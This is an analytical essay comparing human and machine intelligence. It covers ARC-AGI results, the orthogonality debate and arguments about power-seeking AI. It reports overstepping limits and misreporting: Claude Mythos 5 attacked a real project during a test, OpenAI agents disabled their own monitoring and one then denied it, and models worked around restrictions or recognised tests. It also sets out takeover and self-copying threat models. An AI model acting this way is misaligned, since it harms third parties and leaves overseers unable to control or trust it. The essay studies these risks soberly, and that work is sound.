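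The cost per puzzle fell quickly too. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $3,460 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think later passed 96% at about $7 per puzzle and scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $14 per puzzle.

The foundation also runs competitions with strict limits on computing. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 among 1,455 teams. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2, using a freely available language model and four graphics chips for twelve hours.

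ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency directly. If a typical good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a larger number a, the machine gets (h/a)² of the credit, so a machine that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule does not count internal computation. A machine can therefore calculate for an hour before each move and still be scored as efficient.

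In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and the whole test cost about $26,000. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. With the notes alone, lowering the reasoning effort to medium reduced the score to 38.6% and raised the cost to about $48,000, because Astra took more moves to finish the games.

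OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in an older model, which improved when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with retained reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the restricted ranking at 81.2%. The restriction lets the foundation compare companies' models on equal terms, but it makes the comparison with people unfair in Firestone's sense, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

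### Did the machines learn or had they practised?

By Chollet's definition, a high score shows intelligence only if it didn't come from priors or training. The foundation suspects that developers' models had been trained on puzzles like those in the first two versions of ARC. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that ARC data influenced its training, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on that training.

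Pfister and Jud criticise the puzzles because every rule combines a few basic operations, and a program can test a proposed rule against the examples before it answers. They think o3 succeeded by trying enormous numbers of combinations. They argue that this doesn't work for most practical problems, because a wrong attempt has consequences. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine has already spoiled the drink.

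ARC-AGI-3 meets part of this objection by counting every action against the score. Its designers also ran up to a million random actions on each game to check that luck would not get anyone past the introductory level. A model can still try moves in its own simulation of a game, but it must learn the rules first. Frieder's system did this by writing down which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out, without any training on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the public ranking.

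So at least some of the success on ARC-AGI-3 comes from learning during the test. We don't know how efficient this learning is by Chollet's full formula, because nobody has measured how much relevant information the models already had from training. Nobody has measured how much people have from evolution and childhood either.

Success at these games also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, considers the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees. Which system ranks higher therefore depends partly on who chooses the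 tasks. Faisal reports that the foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas.

### Are people general intelligences?

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, rejects Chollet's use of people as the standard for general intelligence. He argues that human-level intelligence differs from general intelligence because people are good at only some kinds of problem, while a truly general system could learn to solve problems in any domain. Neural networks can already do some things that people can't, such as telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists had not known was possible.

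The AI researcher Yann LeCun has supported a similar view with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Even if each connection stored ten bits, the brain could be in at most 2^(10¹⁵) states, so it could learn only a tiny fraction of these ways to sort the inputs.

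But the same calculation applies to every machine of finite size. Pfister and Jud mention the related "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can beat others only on problems with some regularity. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this because it gives simple environments more weight. Nothing finite is general if generality means being able to learn anything, but people and machines can both be general to different degrees if it means being able to learn a wide range of things. The second definition requires choosing which range to use.

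Chollet limits testing to problems that matter to humans, since we have no access to other problems. Pfister and Jud would rather test machines in the widest possible variety of artificial worlds, including a universe with four dimensions of space. People might do badly there, and the human score would be one among others instead of the standard.

People can also extend what they can compute, given enough paper and time. Someone could carry out the retina network's calculations by hand, as Searle follows his rule book. Whether that person recognises the pattern in the retina depends on whether the written instructions count as part of the person's ability. The same question arose about a transformer's working space.

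### Resemblance as a formal criterion

Both measures above score what a system achieves, whether or not it resembles a human. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, instead makes resemblance the criterion, defining intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. Given some frames from Studio Ghibli films, for example, an intelligent system would draw new ones that judges couldn't tell from the originals.

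Let S be the given examples and Ŝ the ones that the system produces. Each judge f in a chosen set F rates every item from 0 to 1, and a rule σ, such as taking the average, combines the judge's ratings of each group. The system is ε-intelligent for this concept if

Δ = max over f in F of | σ(f's ratings of S) − σ(f's ratings of Ŝ) | ≤ ε

Suppose one judge gives the real frames an average of 0.90 and the machine's frames 0.88, while another gives them 0.80 and 0.70. The largest gap is 0.10, so the machine passes if ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05. Ng uses the supremum of these gaps, which also covers infinite sets of judges. The Turing test is a special case in which the concept is human conversation and the judges are people.

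Ng accepts that a system can be intelligent in this sense without learning or consciousness, and that memorisation can be enough. Block's lookup table would therefore be highly intelligent at conversation. A photocopier would do even better with the film frames, because if it returned S, Ŝ would equal S, every judge would rate both groups the same, and Δ would be exactly 0. Requiring new examples would exclude the photocopier, but the definition would then need a way to decide which differences from the originals count as new.

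The result also depends on the judges. Ng's example of an abstract concept is transport for people, for which a horse and a car are both good examples. A judge who looks for legs will tell them apart, but one who gives everything the same rating will not. Ng requires judges precise enough for the chosen ε and selects concepts by their usefulness. This makes the definition workable but leaves the most important decisions outside the mathematics, and a completely formal criterion can still measure only similar behaviour.

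### What a common scale can miss

Two systems can score the same on a scale even if they work in quite different ways. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model may solve an ARC-AGI-3 game in as many actions as a person without learning the same abstractions or revising the same hypotheses.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the score of any agent, even one that no Turing machine could imitate. An agent's rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights of all the environments. Almost all of its score must therefore come from a finite number of environments and a finite number of moves in each. A table can list what the agent would do in every situation that could arise during those moves, and a larger table can cover more of the score. So even if Lucas were right that minds exceed all machines, some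 lookup table would score within a millionth of the most intelligent mind.

Chollet's measure does better with the table, because all of the table's skill comes from priors. But the measure can't distinguish between two equally efficient learners if only one understands what it is doing, as Searle would say of a person and a computer.

Some differences in kind appear when researchers vary the conditions. A wider display distinguished the two calculators, and longer lists of cup swaps could distinguish a transformer that must answer in a single pass from one that can write down its steps. Separate scores for each length would show this difference better than one average.

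However, a large gap on a scale does not establish a difference in kind. In March 2026, people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while leading models scored below 1%. Six months later, a model of the same general type scored 99.9%. The low scores in March did not mean that machines were incapable of exploring an unfamiliar world and finding a goal in it.

There may also be differences that never affect a score under any conditions. Some of these are still observable. A biologist can see that a bacterium makes its own parts and a computer doesn't, even if both do equally well on every test. Other proposed differences, such as Ross's distinction between truly adding and merely simulating addition, would be undetectable by any instrument.

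A difference that never affects performance can't, by definition, help predict what a system will do, but it could still matter for how people ought to treat the system. Suppose two robots plead in exactly the same way not to be damaged, but only one would suffer. The difference would matter a great deal morally, even though their scores were identical. To act on it, we would have to know which robot would suffer. We couldn't learn this from their behaviour, so we would need a well-supported theory of which physical processes produce suffering, and nobody has one yet.

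## Whether judging the danger must wait for the distinction

If two robots would behave alike in every situation, they are equally dangerous, even if only one of them can suffer. A difference between human and machine minds therefore bears on danger only if it shows, in at least some conditions, in what machines do. Farisco, Evers and Salles consider an understanding of intelligence a prerequisite for much of AI ethics, and Dumouchel expects the distinction to improve our view of AI's dangers. One could defend a strict version of their claim as follows:

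1. How dangerous a system is depends on what it would do in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Its past behaviour does not settle what it would do in those conditions.
3. Its capacities do settle this.
4. So we must understand what machines' capacities are, and how they differ from ours, before we can judge how dangerous machines are.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Untested conditions matter because a company can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations its users will create. But some harm happens in ordinary conditions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) mentions people who became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their unhealthy beliefs. To find out how common this is, we need records of ordinary conversations and their consequences, not a theory of what the chatbot would do in new situations.

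*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) gives the best defence of the claim that past behaviour settles little. The usual guarantees of machine learning assume that a system will meet the same mixture of situations in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human world keeps changing in ways that break this assumption. They use an example from the physicist Ole Peters to show how averages can mislead. Each round of a game multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply one player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with 0.9⁵⁰ of the original sum, or about half a percent. The world will have only one history with powerful AI, and an average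 over many trials may be a poor guide to a single history.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests themselves. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct programs.

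Landgrebe and Smith call the fear that AI will wipe out humanity hyperbole. But if high test scores don't guarantee that a model will perform well in new conditions, good conduct in tests doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in new conditions either, so doubts about testing are a reason for more caution. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to rely on their separate argument that general machine intelligence is impossible, which depends on the doubtful claim that engineers can build only what they can predict.

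Evidence can be useful without settling a question. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they learned a lot about its risks in that time from its effects on patients. We can learn about the risks of AI in the same way, as long as systems behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere.

### Models that recognise tests

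In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and no active safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it about such an attack separately, its answers often described the attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested.

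The newer models may have better tendencies, or they may only be better at detecting tests. Suppose a model would attack in 5% of real situations but never attacks when it detects a test. If it never detects one, it has about an 8% chance of completing 50 tests without an attack (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so a clean record would be good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. If it detects nine tests out of ten, that chance rises to about 78% (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), and a clean record would be very weak evidence.

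A model may also write that it is in a test without behaving differently as a result. The replays with Mythos 5 don't establish that believing the target was real made no difference, because we don't know whether the model believed what the researchers told it.

A system can recognise a test without any understanding. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full emission controls when it detected a laboratory test. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use. They can also look for internal features that represent being in a test, suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. This research requires knowing how a particular model works, but not how it differs from a person.

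### Capacity does not settle conduct

The claim that capacities settle what a system will do is too strong. Nearly every driver can steer into a crowd, but hardly any do. Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack would be harmful, but it attacked anyway. To judge the danger, we also need to know what a system tends to do and what people have connected it to.

A missing capacity is more informative, because a system that can't do something won't do it. If someone proved that machines could never plan more than a few steps ahead, we could rule out many dangers without studying their tendencies. Most of the proposed criteria don't establish anything so definite. The theorem about transformers that must answer in a single pass sets a limit, but that limit no longer applies once the model may write down its steps.

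Needing to know a machine's capacities doesn't mean we need to know how they differ from ours. Parents deciding whether a dog is safe with children ask how hard it can bite and how it reacts when a child pulls its tail. They don't have to settle whether the dog perceives the child in the same sense as they do, which is the question Boyle's transformative view of reason addresses.

### From a difference in kind to opposite conclusions

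Jaeger, who separates organisms from algorithms because organisms make themselves, calls the escape of an autonomous general AI with harmful goals "an extremely unlikely scenario". He would rather people worried about how today's narrow AI affects human behaviour. One of his reasons is that algorithms can affect the world only through the people who use them or through equipment that people provide. This is true, but it offers little protection once people have provided the equipment. After someone gives an agent a web browser and an email account, the agent may take thousands of actions without asking. It may also go beyond what it was given, as Mythos 5 did when it used fake accounts that nobody had given it.

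Landgrebe and Smith rely on the claim that machines have no will. According to the description of their interview *Where this is no will there is no way*, algorithms are not the sort of thing that can want or intend anything. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they add that a machine will never have a will because nobody can model one mathematically. A chess program may not want to win, but it still beats its opponents by selecting moves that lead to checkmate. A program that selected actions leading to control of a company's computers would be dangerous for the same reason, whether or not we called that wanting.

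In *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, an essay for *Time*, the literary scholar William Egginton (2023) draws on Kant to argue that the fear that machines will decide things for themselves is "misplaced". He thinks people always stand at a slight distance from what they perceive, which lets them consider alternatives and regret not choosing them. Memory also needs this distance. If you relived a happy childhood day exactly as it was, you would not be remembering it, because nothing would separate you from that day. In his view, a program has no such distance and only follows instructions. He allows that Kant's philosophy doesn't rule out a different kind of machine that could choose.

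A machine that only follows instructions can do great harm. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and couldn't eat. A machine also doesn't need Kantian freedom to depart from what its makers intended. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

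Andler denies that machines can face situations as people do, and he doubts that human-level AI is near. According to Forestier's account of his book, alarm about such AI often hides more concrete dangers to jobs and privacy, and the danger of replacing politics with technology. In *AI and Human Intelligence*, a review of the same book, the sociologist Arthur Hou-Ming Huang (2026) reports that Andler expects trouble less from a malicious revolt than from AI's lack of common sense. Huang adds that Andler sees a conflict between autonomy and control, because the more autonomous an AI system becomes, the more likely it is to pursue its own goals instead of ours. Andler and Khamassi say that people generally regard autonomy as necessary for finding new problems as well as solving given ones. So a machine that acquired the ability Andler says machines lack might be both more like us and harder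 to control.

Robert Hanna denies even more firmly than Jaeger or Egginton that machines are intelligent, and he is far more alarmed. In *The Myth of AI, The Future of Human Intelligence* (2026), he argues that we ought to ban all giant AI experiments and chatbots. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which could kill everyone without being intelligent. He fears that the people who control the technology will misuse it against everyone else, and that the rest of us will lose our ability to think by relying on it. Hanna and Egginton agree that humans and machines differ in kind but disagree about the danger. Further work on the difference would not settle that disagreement, because Hanna's fears are about how people will use the technology.

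### A danger without intelligence

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, the engineer Ali Hossaini (2025) uses a biological criterion to argue that machines could be dangerous with far less than superhuman intelligence. He adopts the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an agent as something that can reproduce and that captures energy from its surroundings to keep its own chemistry going. Bacteria meet this definition and kill many people without thinking. Slime mould has solved a difficult mathematical problem by changing its shape in response to light. Hossaini worries that engineers could create machines that fuel and copy themselves, and that these might spread like an invasive species long before any machine was clever enough to plot against us.

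He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment. He also wants regular audits of digital systems' energy use to detect agents that nobody intended to create. These proposals have the advantage that inspectors can measure energy but not intentions.

But Hossaini's own examples show that the definition leaves out some of what he fears. He lists smallpox among the invaders that do harm without intelligence, yet he also says that viruses are not alive, because they depend on the energy and machinery of a host's cells. A computer program could spread in the same way. If an agent copied itself onto rented servers, the data centre would pay for the electricity, so a ban on harvesting energy would not affect the agent, though the audits might still find it.

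### Can a clever machine keep a foolish goal?

The dispute over Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends most directly on what "intelligence" means. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards it. For example, a chess program that searches for the best move can, with a small change, search for the worst one. The changed program is as skilful at losing as the original was at winning.

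Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including us. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

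Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. A system can have any goals, however intelligent it is.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends. Because the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

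They then try using one meaning throughout. Suppose first that "intelligence" always means general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. A machine that far surpassed us in every domain should be able to do this too, so it is no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal.

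If "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence, Go programs already have superhuman intelligence at Go. They threaten nobody because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that a bribe might work better than a good move. Müller and Cannon compare current Go programs to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a program can question the problem as the general does, they see no reason why it should not also ask whether winning at Go is worth killing people for. They call it "arbitrary" to draw a line between the thoughts a program is supposed to have and the thoughts it isn't.

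### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so. But to compare that goal with another, it needs a standard. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and the best will nearly always be the goal it already has.

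The exceptions are bargains. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures the paperclip maker, offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it will change its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip within reach if it refuses. The paperclip maker agrees because that produces more paperclips, and so revises its final goal by purely instrumental reasoning.

Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing so. Likewise, a Go machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. The machine's only standard for "bad" is "leading to fewer wins at Go", and by that standard the thought may be false.

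This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the machine can consider any means but judges them all by the same standard. Häggström sees one way his reply could fail. Moral facts might exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to discover them, and knowing them might be enough to make the agent act on them. All three claims would have to be true, and philosophers dispute each one. Even then we might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing us with something happier.

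Since Häggström can't rule out this possibility, he treats it as a matter of probability. Suppose someone gives the possibility a 30% chance, thinks it would remove the danger completely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10% = 7%, which is lower but hardly reassuring.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. We don't know whether language models have one. The experiments with Mythos 5 do bear on the step that Müller and Cannon find hard to accept, in which a machine reaches a moral conclusion and isn't moved by it. When asked, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would be harmful, but it attacked when it had a task to do. It may not have considered the question while working, or it may have considered it and carried on. Either way, its ability to give the moral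 answer didn't control what it did. Müller and Cannon could reply that a more intelligent system would connect its moral answers to its actions, and that newer models do attack less. But the newer models also mention tests more often, so we can't yet tell whether they support this reply.

Heylighen makes a different argument against the orthogonality thesis. Language models learn facts and values together, from the same human text, so he thinks the thesis doesn't apply to them. He puts the probability that a model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production would suggest using human flesh at zero. He also argues that no machine could pursue a single goal by removing every obstacle, since there are too many possible obstacles to list. Even chess has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves.

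The chess figure doesn't support Heylighen's conclusion. Programs whose only goal is to win at chess beat every human player while examining only a tiny part of those sequences. Human conquerors didn't need a complete list of obstacles, and an agent seeking power wouldn't either. Heylighen is right that training on human text gives models some human values, which makes a paperclip disaster less likely than if designers picked goals at random, but the risk of harmful steps still isn't negligible. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. Heylighen accepts that an AI trying to help a user might take unethical steps, such as blackmailing the user's boss to keep the user from being fired.

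Even if Müller and Cannon are right, much of the danger remains. They conclude that instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage "if designed or used badly", and that this damage might be catastrophic.

### Danger from capability

An argument about danger can avoid the word "intelligence" almost entirely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says that "very little will rest on the term". He argues in six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

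1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
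4. Some of them will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The reason to expect power-seeking is that power helps with almost any goal. An agent can benefit from having more money or computers, or from being harder to switch off, even if it doesn't enjoy power. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. He put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to over 10% in May 2022. The total is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the total would be about 26%, while at 60% each it would be under 5%.

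Some criteria for telling people from machines matter to this argument, but only if they bear on whether a machine could have the abilities named in its first step. A planner needs a model of causes, so a proof that machines could learn only correlations would undermine the argument. But the theorems of Richens and his colleagues imply that an agent that succeeds at enough long tasks must have learned such a model. Consciousness and self-manufacture would matter only if a machine couldn't plan without them. Bostrom takes a similar position on meaning. In a note that Müller and Cannon quote, he says that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his concerns.

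In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli states the argument using only the ability to achieve ends, and notes that one or more systems short of superintelligence might still threaten humanity's existence.

Carlsmith lists persuasion among the tasks that bring power. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The amount raised is the same whether or not the AI understood its appeal.

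Persuasion has limits, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot argue covertly against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. These experiments also measured what AI could do when people set it to persuade, so they are evidence of a capability that a power-seeking system could use, but not evidence that any system seeks power.

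### Which risks depend on which criterion

A takeover by an agent with its own goals would require long-term planning in a changing world. Whether one could happen therefore depends on the criteria that concern causes and new combinations of ideas, and on whether machines can tell what matters in an unfamiliar situation. It doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem, since a machine could take control of a bank without being able to prove its own consistency.

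The criteria of life and judgment concern where an agent's goals come from and whether it can reconsider them. Even if Jaeger is right that machines can't set their own goals, people can give them harmful goals by mistake, and training can produce goals that nobody chose. A lack of judgment might even make machines more dangerous. Müller and Cannon place some hope in a machine that reflects on a terrible goal and abandons it, but a machine that only follows instructions, as Egginton believes today's programs do, won't reconsider its goals.

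Sauchelli asks whether it would count as our extinction if AI systems survived a takeover and people did not. The answer depends on a philosophical account of what we are. If we are living organisms of a particular species, it would. If we are minds, it might not, because a machine with the right mental life might count as one of us. Most people will want to prevent their own deaths even if this question has not been settled.

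The danger of misuse does not depend on whether a system meets any of the criteria. A criminal who wants a convincing fraudulent letter or a way into a hospital's computers needs a system that can produce one, and the harm to the victims is the same whether or not the system meant what it wrote. To judge this danger, we have to know what models can do, who can use them and how well the safeguards work.

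Accidents depend on how a system behaves when conditions change, so it helps to know how the system gets its answers. A model that has learned the general rule for a drug dose will handle an unusually small patient correctly, while one that relies on typical cases may not. Researchers can investigate this by varying the conditions and examining the model's internal features. The common sense that Andler says AI lacks matters too, but as a matter of degree. A hospital needs to know how often and in what kinds of cases a model overlooks the important detail, more than whether the model could ever face a situation in Andler's sense.

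Misplaced trust is the risk that depends most on the comparison with people, because it comes from treating a machine as a person. We expect a doctor who explains a disease well to notice when a patient is confused and to care about having given bad advice. These expectations are reasonable because we know roughly how people's abilities and concerns go together, but they may be wrong for a model that gives the same explanation. Users can check how often a chatbot gets facts right, but they can't check in the same way whether it cares about them. Whether they are wrong to trust it as a friend depends on the questions about judgment and consciousness that remain unsettled.
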